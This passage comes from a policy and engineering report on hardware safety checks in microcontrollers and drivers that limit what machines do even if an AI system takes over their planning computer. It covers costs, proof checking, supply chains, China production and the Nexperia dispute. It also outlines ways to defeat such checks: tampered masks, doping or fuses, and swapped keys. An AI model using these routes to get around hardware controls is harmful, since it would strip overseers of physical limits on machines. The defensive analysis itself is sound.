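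Leroy solved this by accepting only programs in which the stack is empty at every branch and each register holds one type of value throughout. The card then has nothing to record where execution paths meet, so about 100 bytes of memory are enough. Many ordinary applets break these rules, so a desktop computer rewrites them before download. Nobody has to trust that computer, because the card's verifier rejects any applet that breaks type safety. Rewriting barely changed the size of the test programs, which totaled 35 KB.

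The verifier took 9 KB of code on one small processor and 4.5 KB in a hand-written version for another. Leroy estimated that a typical card would take about one second to verify each kilobyte of an applet. The estimate was preliminary because a licensee was still building the version for real cards.

A rival method is closer to proof-carrying code, because the supplier works out the types in advance and sends them with the applet. The card then only has to confirm the types, but they took up half as much space as the program on average, and slightly more than the program for one small applet. A proof about a motor controller would raise the same problem, because the chip would save time but need memory to receive the proof.

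Type safety is also a much weaker property than "this arm never exceeds its speed limit". To check proofs of stronger properties, a chip would need a general proof language such as Metamath. A Metamath proof is a list of steps, each of which cites an axiom or an earlier theorem and substitutes new expressions for its variables. The checker only makes these substitutions and compares the resulting strings of symbols, so it can be very short. Metamath's library of theorems is much larger. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that it held more than 23,000, and a proof may cite any of them. A small chip could store just the few theorems its own rule needs, or receive the others along with their proofs.

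The easiest solution is to check the proof on a larger computer, which verifies it once and signs the program. The chip then only performs secure boot, which makes formal proof practical for a 60-cent chip. Leroy considered this for smart cards and listed its drawbacks: the card depends on outside tools, someone has to distribute the signing keys, and it is unclear who is liable if the tools approve a faulty applet. In a safety regime, the signing computer would also become an obvious target.

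### Short cryptographic proofs

A large computer could verify the long proof, or run some other agreed program, and produce a succinct cryptographic proof, which is a short string showing that it did so correctly. The chip would check only this string, so the long proof would stay off the chip and the large computer would need less trust.

An open-source project called zkmcu has measured how long this takes on the Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W board, which has a 150 MHz microcontroller. According to zkmcu's *Benchmarks*, a proof in the Groth16 system is only 256 bytes long and takes 0.96 seconds to check for the simplest statement, or 1.18 seconds for one from a real application that proves membership of a group. Later improvements cut the simplest case to 0.55 seconds, according to zkmcu's *Prior-art survey*. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and then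 has to destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

STARKs, a newer kind of proof, need no such setup and can be faster to check, but they are much longer. The project's chip checked a 31 KB STARK in 75 milliseconds. It proved a toy statement about a sequence of Fibonacci numbers, at a conjectured security level of 95 bits, meaning a forger would need roughly 2⁹⁵ steps. A stronger version took 1.6 seconds to check, according to zkmcu's *PQ-Semaphore at 128-bit on a $7 microcontroller* (2026). It proved group membership at 128-bit security and was designed to withstand quantum computers.

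The Groth16 and 95-bit STARK checks each need about 100 KB of working memory, 50 times as much as a signature check. Special circuits help with speed more than with memory. *Efficient Pairings and ECC for Embedded Systems* (Unterluggauer and Wenger, 2014) presents a small accelerator that made a pairing, the most compute-intensive operation in a Groth16 check, up to six times faster. *A Low-Power BLS12-381 Pairing Crypto-Processor for Internet-of-Things Security Applications* (2022) describes a dedicated chip that cuts the energy needed about a hundredfold. This kind of check is therefore possible in a good microcontroller, but still far from routine.

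### Fitting a check into a 100-microsecond control cycle

A motor controller that updates its output 10,000 times a second has 100 microseconds for each cycle. At 170 MHz, this is 17,000 clock ticks, and the ordinary control calculation uses some of them. The table compares the measured times with one cycle.

| Check | Chip speed | Time | Motor cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES on 32 bytes | 170 MHz | 41–52 µs | about 0.5 |
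| AES on 32 bytes | 32 MHz | 149–180 µs | 1.5–1.8 |
| RSA-3072 signature | 170 MHz | 22 ms | 220 |
| P-256 signature | 170 MHz | 38–45 ms | 380–450 |
| P-256 signature | 32 MHz | 422–481 ms | 4,220–4,810 |
| ML-DSA-44 signature (quantum-resistant) | 32 MHz | 87–123 ms | 870–1,230 |
| STARK, toy statement | 150 MHz | 75 ms | 750 |
| Groth16, simplest statement | 150 MHz | 0.96 s | 9,630 |

Only the shared-key method fits within a cycle, and in software it would use about half the cycle. A public-key check in software is hundreds of times too slow, and even a circuit that verified P-256 signatures a hundred times faster would need almost four cycles. ML-DSA-44, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, takes about a quarter as long as P-256 on the slower chip. However, it needs 5 to 10 KB of working memory, and its signatures are 2,420 bytes long instead of 64.

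However, one permission can cover many control cycles. The authority can approve a range of behaviour for a period, such as "for the next ten seconds, keep this joint below 90 degrees and 60 degrees a second". The chip verifies the signature once, then compares a few numbers against those limits in every cycle. A 45-millisecond signature check every ten seconds uses less than half a percent of the processor's time, and the chip can run it in the gaps between control cycles, before the previous permission expires.

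Some limits need slightly more than a comparison, because a moving arm cannot stop at once. Suppose the joint is at angle θ, moving towards the limit θ_max at speed ω, and the motor can always slow it by at least *a*. The joint needs a further ω²/2*a* to stop, so the chip has to test in every cycle whether

θ + ω²/2*a* ≤ θ_max

and brake as soon as the test fails. At 60 degrees a second, with *a* at 600 degrees per second squared, the stopping distance is 3 degrees, so braking starts at 87 degrees. The joint moves only 0.006 degrees between tests, and a slightly lower limit covers that. The test itself takes two multiplications, an addition and a comparison.

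An engineer can prove once, on an ordinary computer, that a controller with this test never exceeds the limit if the braking assumption is true. Secure boot ensures that the chip runs that controller, and the signed permission sets θ_max. The rest of the program can be faulty or even malicious, as long as it cannot alter the test or reach the motor without passing the test. Many newer microcontrollers have memory protection that can keep the test separate from the rest of the program.

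Keeping the verified part small also matters for speed. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes a method for turning programs verified in the proof assistant Rocq into microcontroller firmware. On three test tasks, such as decoding smart card messages, the method's bytecode version executed 191 to 589 times as many instructions as ordinary Rust code. At that rate, a control calculation of 1,000 instructions would be far too slow, but a 20-instruction limit test would just about fit in a control cycle. Verified code can run much faster than this. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, produces code that runs nearly as fast as that of conventional compilers.

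The design also has to specify what happens when a permission runs out. A factory arm can brake and hold its position, but a drone that stops its motors will fall. Machines like the drone need a fallback they can carry out without permission, such as a slow landing. However, an attacker who can block messages can force the machine into that fallback.

### What 0.1 square millimetres costs

The extra silicon for a checking circuit costs less than a cent. A chip's manufacturing cost is roughly proportional to its area. Suppose that a processed wafer costs $2,200, a plausible price at mature nodes. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so 0.1 square millimetres costs

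$2,200 × 0.1 / 70,700 ≈ 0.3 cents.

A 200-millimetre wafer has less than half the area, so the same circuit costs 0.7 cents at the same wafer price. Smaller wafers tend to be cheaper, though.

A signature circuit should fit in that area even on an old process. The memory in STMicroelectronics' accelerator holds 5,336 bytes, or about 43,000 bits. At 90 nanometres, each one-bit memory cell takes up about one square micrometre, so the memory needs around 0.04 square millimetres. Small elliptic-curve accelerators use something like 10,000 logic gates, which add about 0.03 square millimetres. Control circuits and wiring would bring the total to around 0.1 square millimetres, or perhaps a third of that at 40 nanometres. These areas are rough estimates, not measurements of a real product.

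| | 5-cent chip | 60-cent chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit, 300 mm wafer (0.3 cents) | 6% | 0.5% |
| Signature circuit, 200 mm wafer (0.7 cents) | 14% | 1.2% |

A vendor that sells chips for 60 cents would hardly notice this cost. But it would equal 6% to 14% of the price of the 5-cent chips that Cmsemicon and similar vendors sell, which could decide who wins an order. Many of the cheapest chips could not use software instead of the circuit, because they have only a few kilobytes of program memory and the software needs at least 13. Putting the circuit in all of the roughly 31 billion microcontrollers that vendors ship each year would cost about $100 million to $220 million, or up to 1% of the industry's revenue.

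Checking succinct proofs would cost much more. At 90 nanometres, 100 KB of working memory takes up about 0.8 square millimetres and costs between 2.5 and 6 cents. That could double the price of the cheapest chips.

Besides the silicon, the vendor has to pay to design and test the circuit, load keys into chips on the production line, and keep the master keys safe for as long as the machines are in use, which can be decades for industrial equipment. These costs depend little on the size of the chip, so they too are largest relative to price for cheap chips.

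### Which power chips could hold a check

A bare power transistor can't check anything because it has no memory or logic. It has three terminals and conducts whenever the voltage on its control terminal is high enough. Diodes and simple power modules can't check anything either, which rules out most of the market for discrete power devices and modules.

Gate drivers and motor drivers are more promising because many already contain logic and a data connection to the microcontroller. They receive a pulse every few tens of microseconds, so they can't verify a signature on each pulse. But a driver could keep its output switched off until the microcontroller sends a valid permission, and switch it off again if no new permission arrives in time. Someone who cut the wires and connected a different microcontroller would still need a valid permission.

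The circuit would cost more in the driver chip. Makers often use processes of 130 to 180 nanometres for chips that handle high voltages, and at 180 nanometres the signature circuit would take up about 0.3 square millimetres, or about 2 cents' worth of a 200-millimetre wafer. A determined builder could also avoid the driver, because a few ordinary transistors and resistors can do the same job, though less well.

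Texas Instruments and other vendors already sell battery gauge chips that hold a secret key and answer a challenge from the device, which lets a phone or power tool reject a counterfeit battery. A drone battery could use the same mechanism in reverse and supply full power only to a flight controller that proves its identity. This would be a useful second barrier, but the owner could replace the battery with bare cells.

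Some vendors also combine a microcontroller and a gate driver on one chip. This is probably the best place for a check, because the chip handles commands as angles and speeds and has no exposed wire between the check and the driver. Someone could still tamper with the connection from the driver to the power transistors.

### A chip has no record of what it controls

The main objection to this approach is that a microcontroller vendor doesn't know how its chips will be used. The same part may run a toy, an insulin pump or a centrifuge. The same signal from the same pin may light a lamp in one product and open a chlorine valve in another. The vendor can build in a circuit that enforces limits, but it doesn't know what those limits should be.

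The device maker knows more. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, knows how far the motor has to turn to deliver one millilitre, so it can limit the flow. But the chip cannot detect from the motor which drug is in the syringe, and a flow rate that is harmless for salt water may be fatal for a strong painkiller. The chip also depends on its sensors, so if someone feeds it a false reading of the motor's angle, it will apply the limit to the wrong number.

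Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a more general version of this objection, that proofs are about models, not the physical world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not crash the computer. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

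Driverless cars are a closer comparison. Their makers have strong commercial reasons to prove that the cars won't crash, and they use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with such a proof. Dickson concludes that the best we can hope for is guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". For larger threats, such as engineered viruses, he argues that nobody has the models or data to start on a proof.

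Omohundro replies that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are feasible, and do not have to verify existing ones. He adds that physicists have a complete set of laws for everyday conditions, that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules, and that AI will soon make proofs much easier to produce. He says his goal is to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, for example by ruling out software security holes and leaks of secret keys.

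The point about physics is weak. An engineer can't work out how worn a particular gearbox is from the laws of physics alone, and the stopping-distance test fails if the arm picks up a load too heavy for the motor to slow at rate *a*. The prediction about AI has held up much better, since AI systems now prove major open theorems, but a better prover doesn't fix a wrong model of the arm.

For small chips, the argument about design is the one that matters. A limit on a joint's speed covers a short period and relies on a simple model, so it is the kind of guarantee that Dickson concedes is possible. Other critics also leave room for such guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but denies that this could replace other work on AI safety.

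This narrows the second claim. A vendor can cheaply supply a circuit that keeps a chip within signed limits. Whether those limits prevent harm depends on the device maker, or whoever else writes and signs them for each of many thousands of products, and binding five vendors doesn't get that work done.

### Flaws that many devices share

A checking circuit can also be faulty, and one mistake can spread widely, as two flaws in the cryptographic code of Infineon's secure chips did.

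In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in the code that some chips used to generate RSA keys. The flaw let outsiders work out some private keys from the public ones. The code was in identity cards, login tokens and the security modules of laptops from several manufacturers. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders could update them.

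In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with physical possession of a device and specialist equipment could use it to recover the device's secret key. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels. It affected the popular YubiKey 5 login tokens, and owners could not fix existing tokens because their firmware cannot be updated.

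Neither flaw would directly defeat secure boot or the verification of signed permissions, because the checking chip holds only a public key for those tasks. EUCLEAK shows a risk to attestation, which relies on a secret in every chip. The attack requires physical possession of the device, which protects most people's login tokens but wouldn't stop someone who wants to modify his own drone. ROCA could do wider damage, because if an authority had generated its signing key with the faulty code, an outsider could work out the key and sign permissions for every machine that trusts that key.

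Vendor concentration makes this worse because an attacker who finds a flaw in one firm's design could reach as many chips as a government might hope to reach by regulating that firm, and a few firms' designs go into billions of chips. If the checking program is in permanent memory, nobody can repair it without replacing the chip. If the vendor can update it, the update system needs protection too, since anyone who stole the update key could switch off the check everywhere.

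If each vendor designed its own circuit, a mistake in one design would harm only that vendor's customers. A single mandatory design would be easier to inspect and might contain fewer mistakes, but any mistake would affect all five vendors.

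## Who controls what goes into a chip: designer, factory and packaging plant

The third claim in the vendor argument is that microcontroller vendors control what their chips contain. This is largely true of the circuit, because the vendor designs it and other firms copy, cut, test or sell what the vendor gives them. However, some of those firms could switch off a check without changing the design, and a government that opposed the check could order firms on its territory to do so.

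### From circuit design to finished chip

Engineers at the vendor describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. They build it around blocks licensed from other firms, often including the processor core. Software then converts the description into a layout, a set of drawings of every layer of the chip. Engineers can practically add a checking circuit only at this design stage, because every later stage copies the layout. A supplier of processor cores could also offer the circuit but could not impose it on everyone, because vendors can use other cores; heise online lists eight alternatives to the widely used Arm cores.

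A mask maker writes the layout onto a few dozen glass plates, called masks, which the fab uses to print the chip's layers. Some foundries make their own masks, and NXP's *2025 Top Supplier List* includes two specialist firms, Photronics and Tekscend. On many chips, one mask carries the permanent start-up program that performs secure boot, with its ones and zeros drawn as tiny connections. Anyone who altered that mask would change the program in every chip made with it. A full set of masks for a 40-nanometre chip costs roughly $1 million, but replacing one costs far less, so removing a check from a finished design is cheaper than adding one.

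Making the wafer can take as many as 300 steps, according to NXP, and a dishonest fab could weaken a check along the way in ways that are hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a random number generator based on Intel's design. They changed only the doping of a few transistors, meaning the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. An attacker could guess the generator's output, but it still passed standard statistical tests. If a chip used such a generator to create its attestation key, an attacker could work out the key.

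Nobody has publicly documented a foundry tampering with a customer's chip, and a vendor has some chance of catching it. In 2022 Endres Puschner and colleagues photographed chips from 28, 40, 65 and 90-nanometre processes with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files in which they had planted 40 changes. Their software found 37, and all three misses were at 28 nanometres. Most microcontrollers are made on these four processes. But the inspection destroys the chip, and it might miss a change made only to the doping. It also requires the chip's layout, so a government inspector would need the vendor's cooperation.

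The packaging plant saws the wafer into individual chips, connects each one to metal pins and seals it in plastic. It can't easily change a circuit, but it could package a different chip under the same label.

Testing gives more opportunities to defeat the check. The test equipment uses a mode that can read and write almost everything on the chip, and the plant closes this mode after testing by blowing microscopic fuses. Vendors also use fuses to sell one design as several products, switching off some of the memory or features in the cheaper ones. If a test plant left the test mode open, or blew the fuse that disables the check, the checking circuit would do nothing even if it had been built correctly.

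The large vendors do much of their own assembly and testing. Microchip carried out about 67% of its assembly and 69% of its testing in its own plants in fiscal 2026, and NXP also does most of both in-house. GigaDevice has no fabs and contracts out packaging and testing, so it depends on other firms at every stage after design.

### Who holds the keys

For secure boot and signed permissions, the main danger on the production line is that someone replaces the chip's public key. Whoever writes that key decides whose signatures the chip accepts. For secure boot, this is usually the device maker. A permission scheme would add a second public key, belonging to the authority that approves commands. The vendor could include that key in the masks, which makes it hard to replace but leaves no remedy if the authority loses control of its private key. The test plant could instead write the key into each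 chip, but the plant could then write a different one.

Each chip needs a secret key for attestation. A secured computer in the test plant can create these keys and load them onto the chips, but someone who broke into that computer could copy them all. It is safer for each chip to generate its own secret key and release only the matching public key for the vendor to certify. The plant then has no access to the secret keys, and the vendor can keep its certificate-signing key in another country.

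Device makers often load their programs and keys in their own factories, but some pay a contractor or a distributor to do it. Avnet and Arrow, two of the largest distributors, offer this service. A firm that loads the keys could leave secure boot switched off, even if the chip vendor intended it to be on.

### Dependence on foundries

The leading vendors have less control over wafer production than over testing. About 65% of Microchip's sales in fiscal 2026 came from products made at outside foundries, which supply all of its 300-millimetre wafers. NXP's own fabs make integrated circuits at 90 nanometres and larger, so any NXP microcontroller on a finer process must be made elsewhere. Its suppliers include TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries and China's SMIC. According to heise online, the other large European vendors also have some of their microcontrollers made at TSMC, GlobalFoundries or UMC.

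Some vendors are investing in foundries' new fabs. TSMC owns 70% of one under construction in Dresden, and Infineon, NXP and Bosch own 10% each. NXP expects production there to begin in 2028. Infineon will make a new line of car microcontrollers at the plant and others in its existing factories, according to TrendForce's *Infineon Reportedly Set to Build RISC-V Auto MCUs at TSMC Dresden Fab* (2025). NXP also owns 40% of a fab due to open in Singapore in 2027, and the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard owns the rest. These stakes guarantee a share of the output, but NXP warns investors that it often does not control such partnerships.

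The most recent public estimate of TSMC's share of microcontroller production appears to date from May 2021. Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute estimated that TSMC made 60% to 70% of the microcontrollers that vendors outsourced, and about 70% of outsourced car microcontrollers, OCAC News reported. These shares exclude microcontrollers that vendors make themselves. If the industry outsourced 65% of its microcontrollers, matching the outsourced share of Microchip's sales, TSMC would make 39% to 46% of all microcontrollers. If it outsourced 50%, TSMC would make 30% to 35%.

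### Whether vendors are a separate lever

A foundry has more influence over how many chips are made than over what goes into them. During the car chip shortage of 2021, just after the US Commerce Department had met chipmakers and their customers, TSMC said it would raise its microcontroller output by 60% that year by taking capacity from other industries, according to the Taipei Times (2021). In 2022, NXP couldn't get enough wafers from its foundries to meet demand. The foundries had no say in the chips' design in either case.

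Vendors can therefore add a check without persuading the foundry, which will make a chip with a checking circuit as readily as one without. But the vendor depends on the foundry for production, and a government that controls the foundry can stop production or demand changes. So vendors can add a check to an outsourced chip only if that government agrees or doesn't interfere.

A friendly government could also use the foundries as a backup by telling them to refuse designs that have no check. This would reach small vendors outside the top five, including those without fabs. But the foundry would have to recognise a working check in a layout with millions of shapes, or trust a certificate from someone who had examined it. Customers who objected could also switch to another mature-node fab.

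That backup would work better for the newest chips. TSMC reported that in 2025 it made some microcontrollers on its 22-nanometre process and others on N12e, part of its 12-nanometre generation. NXP's S32K5 car microcontrollers use a 16-nanometre process, which far fewer fabs can run. But the controller in a pump or a cheap robot arm doesn't need such a process. TSMC's hold over ordinary microcontrollers will probably weaken as it cuts its mature capacity.

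### Western microcontrollers made in China

Several leading vendors are moving production for Chinese customers into China. STMicroelectronics has gone furthest, transferring its 40-nanometre process for microcontrollers with built-in permanent memory to a fab in Wuxi owned by Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry (Clarke, *ST tips Hua Hong deal to support 'China-for-China' strategy*). Deliveries began in March 2026, according to TrendForce (2026).

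Infineon has a strong reason to follow, since China provides more than a third of its revenue (Ma, 2025, *Infineon revved up on NEV chip needs*). It plans to make its AURIX TC3x car microcontrollers there by 2027 (RX Electronics, *Infineon Advances Localization Strategy in China*). NXP has said it wants to serve customers that require a domestic Chinese supply chain (TechNode, 2024, *NXP to establish a China based chip supply chain for customers*). It already uses three foundries in China (zhangxinyue, 2025) and plans to move full production of some chips there with a local foundry (TrendForce).

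| Vendor | Wafers | Packaging and testing | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | Hua Hong, Wuxi | Own Shenzhen plant and local firms | First STM32H7 models in mass production; STM32H5 and STM32C5 planned by the end of 2026 |
| Infineon | Local fabs | Local firms | AURIX TC3x planned by 2027 |
| NXP | TSMC's Nanjing fab, SMIC and Hua Hong | Own Tianjin plant | Some production in 2025; full local production planned |

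These include the kinds of chip that a physical safety check would need to cover. STMicroelectronics lists pumps as a use of the STM32H5 and motor control as a use of the STM32C5. Other vendors also have plants in China. Renesas packages chips in Beijing and Suzhou, and Texas Instruments owns a fab in Chengdu.

STMicroelectronics says its Chinese-made microcontrollers have exactly the same design as those it makes elsewhere, so a safety-check circuit added to that design would appear in both. To leave it out in China, the company would have to prepare separate masks and could no longer offer customers two interchangeable sources. If the Chinese government did not object, the company would probably keep the check.

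The Chinese government might well object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 AI chip contained a back door, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. A circuit that made Chinese pumps and vehicles wait for a signature from a foreign authority would be far more intrusive than location tracking. Chinese authorities could easily examine such a circuit through certification. One of Infineon's AURIX chips has already passed a Chinese information-security certification for cars, according to RX Electronics, and China could make removing a foreign permission check a condition of passing.

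It might be possible to use the same circuit everywhere with different keys, so that chips made in China accept permissions from a Chinese authority and chips made elsewhere accept them from another. This could still protect against an AI system that had taken over a machine's planning computer, if the Chinese authority wanted that protection. The arrangement would give other governments no control over what that authority approved.

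The vendor could detect some tampering by inspecting samples, and it could refuse to certify chips from a plant it no longer trusted. But it could not stop a fab that had its masks and process from making more chips. Chinese factories would also put some of these chips into drones, appliances and robots for export, so a version without a check would reach other countries.

### The Nexperia dispute

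In October 2025, a dispute over the Dutch chip vendor Nexperia tested what happens when governments exert control over different parts of one production chain. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes transistors, diodes and simple logic chips, many of which sell for a few cents. Its fabs are in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of its Chinese subsidiary, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

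On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government, citing national security, ordered Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide not to change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. It used a 1952 law that lets it intervene to keep essential goods available. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. China's commerce ministry banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October.

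Car makers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut production in the United States and Canada. That same month, the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in Dongguan after a dispute over payment, and the plant began to run short of them.

The Chinese and Dutch governments then backed down, at least partly. After a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban in November. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but it was still undecided who would run the company.

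Nexperia has since become two businesses. The Chinese subsidiary can't get wafers from the European fabs, and the Dutch head office can't use the Chinese packaging plants. The subsidiary said in April 2026 that it would be able to buy all its wafers in China by the second half of the year (van Gerven, 2026, *Nexperia China shifts to full local chip production amid geopolitical split*). The subsidiary's head told Yicai Global in September that early production on 12-inch wafers from Chinese manufacturers had begun in July and August. He expected the three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

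Wingtech and Nexperia have not settled their dispute. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants for carrying out or assisting "discriminatory restrictive measures" (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). In November 2026 Nexperia brought its own claim for $2 billion, alleging that Wingtech and others had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and says it has not formally received a summons (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

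The dispute shows that cheap mature-node chips can briefly be a chokepoint. Car makers keep small stocks and have to test replacement parts before using them, so a missing transistor worth a few cents can stop an assembly line. But the Chinese subsidiary went from looking for new wafers to early production in about nine months. Its new parts are sometimes cheaper than the old ones, because a 12-inch wafer yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as an 8-inch one. These are the subsidiary's own figures, and its recovery may be incomplete, since industry insiders told Yicai Global that competitors had probably taken some of its business. Even so, a threat to cut off supply would be a poor way to keep a safety check in place for decades if it loses most of its effect within a year.

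A microcontroller would be harder to replace than a transistor, because its design is more complicated and the customer has written software for it. But a Chinese fab that already made the same microcontroller for its Western vendor would have the masks and the process, so in a similar dispute it could start much closer to full production than Nexperia's subsidiary did.

Packaging gives the host country more power over chips than its reputation suggests. Most of Nexperia's finished chips came out of Dongguan, so China could block them even though the wafers were made in Europe. NXP says it chooses packaging sites more for cost than for technical reasons, because packaging is usually simpler than making wafers. It packages microcontrollers in Tianjin, where China could block them with a similar order even if the wafers come from Texas. NXP is better protected than Nexperia was, because its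 plants in Taiwan and Malaysia also package microcontrollers.

The vendor's name has also become a less reliable guide to who made a chip. A Dutch rule could bind the head office, but the head office doesn't control what the Chinese plants produce. It hasn't even had a substantive reply to its requests for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Other vendors that enforced a foreign safety rule in their Chinese plants might face a damages claim like Wingtech's.

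### After the chip is sold

Vendors lose track of many of their chips soon after making them. Microchip has about 101,000 customers and made 47% of its sales through distributors in fiscal 2026. One distributor, Avnet, accounted for 23% of NXP's revenue in 2025. GigaDevice's distributors own the chips they buy, which may pass through several more resellers before reaching a device maker.

Western components continued to turn up in newly made Russian missiles and drones after governments had banned their export and the vendors had stopped selling to Russia. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Investigators found an STM32F103, a general-purpose microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, in the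 flight controller of captured Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. The chip is cheap and widely available, so a Russian buyer doesn't need to deal directly with the vendor.

This is strong evidence against any scheme that relies on vendors choosing their customers, but weaker evidence against a built-in check, because the check stays in the chip wherever the chip ends up. If every STM32 needed a valid permission to drive a motor, a smuggled one would need it too.

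Today, general-purpose microcontrollers normally leave the vendor with secure boot switched off, and the device maker turns it on after loading a program and a key. A drone maker that didn't want the safety check could leave secure boot off. To prevent this, vendors would have to ship chips locked, and every customer would need some form of authorisation before running a first test program. STMicroelectronics alone has more than 200,000 customers, including many that have nothing to do with dangerous machines.

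## How vendors could be made to add the check, and what earlier built-in controls achieved

The fourth claim in the vendor argument is that someone can get vendors to add the check. Governments could probably require this by law. Companies under EU, Japanese or American jurisdiction earn almost four-fifths of microcontroller revenue, and the EU already regulates the security of chips sold in its market. But no government appears to require a general-purpose microcontroller to check whether an action is safe, and vendors have little reason to add the check voluntarily. Getting a few vendors to add it might also not be enough, since several earlier built-in controls failed even though only one or two companies had to adopt them.

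### Governments with authority over the vendors

The EU has the most direct authority, because three of the five largest vendors are incorporated there. Infineon is German, NXP is Dutch, and STMicroelectronics is legally Dutch, although its head office is near Geneva. The French and Italian governments jointly own about 27.5% of STMicroelectronics. These three vendors earn 55.6% of world microcontroller revenue. Japan's Renesas brings the total to 71.2%, so the EU and Japan could cover most of the market without the United States.

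Individual EU countries have less freedom than those headquarters suggest, because the EU sets most product rules jointly so that goods can move freely between its members. A German law on what every microcontroller must contain would probably conflict with that system, although Germany could still pay for checked chips or buy them for public projects. France and Italy can put pressure on STMicroelectronics as shareholders, but Switzerland, which hosts the head office, has no comparable stake. The Dutch order against Nexperia froze the company's assets and staffing, which is much easier than specifying a circuit and making engineers design it.

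The United States has direct authority over Microchip and Texas Instruments. It also has some influence over the other vendors, because most of them use American chip-design software and US export rules can cover foreign chips made with American technology. Those rules normally determine who may buy a chip, but a government could also make a built-in check a condition of sale. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan already coordinate on these chips. They put processors and controllers in the top tier of their shared list of goods to keep out of Russia. The list shows that these governments can agree on a rule for cheap chips, although Western microcontrollers still reached Russian drones.

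A government can also regulate chips by where they are sold. An EU sales rule would cover every vendor in the European market, including GigaDevice and Cmsemicon, so it wouldn't depend on five firms having 80% of revenue. However, it wouldn't cover the chips those five firms sell in India or Brazil. A rule for companies based in the EU could cover such exports, but it would not cover Chinese vendors.

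### What each vendor would gain and lose

Some vendors would benefit more than others from a compulsory check. The gains and losses below are judgements based on what each firm sells.

| Vendor | Main governments with authority | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Germany, through EU law | More demand for security technology it already sells for bank cards and passports | Sales in China, which provides over a third of its revenue |
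| NXP | Netherlands, through EU law | A further barrier to cheap rivals in the car market | Chinese car makers |
| Renesas | Japan | The same barrier in the car market | Appliance and consumer sales, where buyers care most about price |
| STMicroelectronics | Netherlands, France and Italy, through EU law | More demand for its chips with signature circuits | Small developers who don't want locked chips |
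| Microchip | United States | An advantage over small rivals that can't afford certification | Sales of its separate authentication chips, which a built-in circuit could replace |

Lost customers would probably cost a vendor more than the circuit would. Putting a signature circuit in every microcontroller would cost at most about 1% of the industry's revenue. Suppose a vendor has a gross margin of 45%, meaning that it keeps 45 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. It would lose the same amount of profit if

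1% / 0.45 ≈ 2.2%

of its sales went to other vendors. Infineon earned about $5.1 billion from microcontrollers in 2025, so for Infineon this would be roughly $110 million of sales.

A vendor that acted alone could easily lose more than that, because its customers could switch to any of the other four large vendors. If all five acted together, customers who disliked the check would have to switch to a smaller vendor, and car makers would have few to choose from. Each vendor therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if it thinks the check is a good idea.

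### Whether competition law allows a joint decision

The five vendors could write a shared technical standard with fairly little legal risk. EU law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, other firms can use it on fair terms, and nobody has to adopt it. A voluntary standard doesn't solve the vendors' problem, though, because customers can still move to a vendor that ignores it.

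A promise by all five to stop selling chips without the check would be riskier. To qualify for an exemption, the vendors would have to show that the agreement brings real benefits, that users get a fair share of them, that it restricts competition no more than necessary, and that enough competition remains. The Commission accepted such an argument in 1999, when the makers of over 90% of Europe's washing machines agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Microcontroller vendors would struggle to produce a comparable estimate, because the harm that a motor check would prevent is harder to measure than electricity use.

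Agreements about technical features can also be cartels. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety check would improve the product rather than limit it, but regulators would still be suspicious of an agreement that also kept cheap rivals out. American and Japanese authorities would apply their own tests. Legislation avoids the problem, because vendors can each obey the law without an agreement.

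### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

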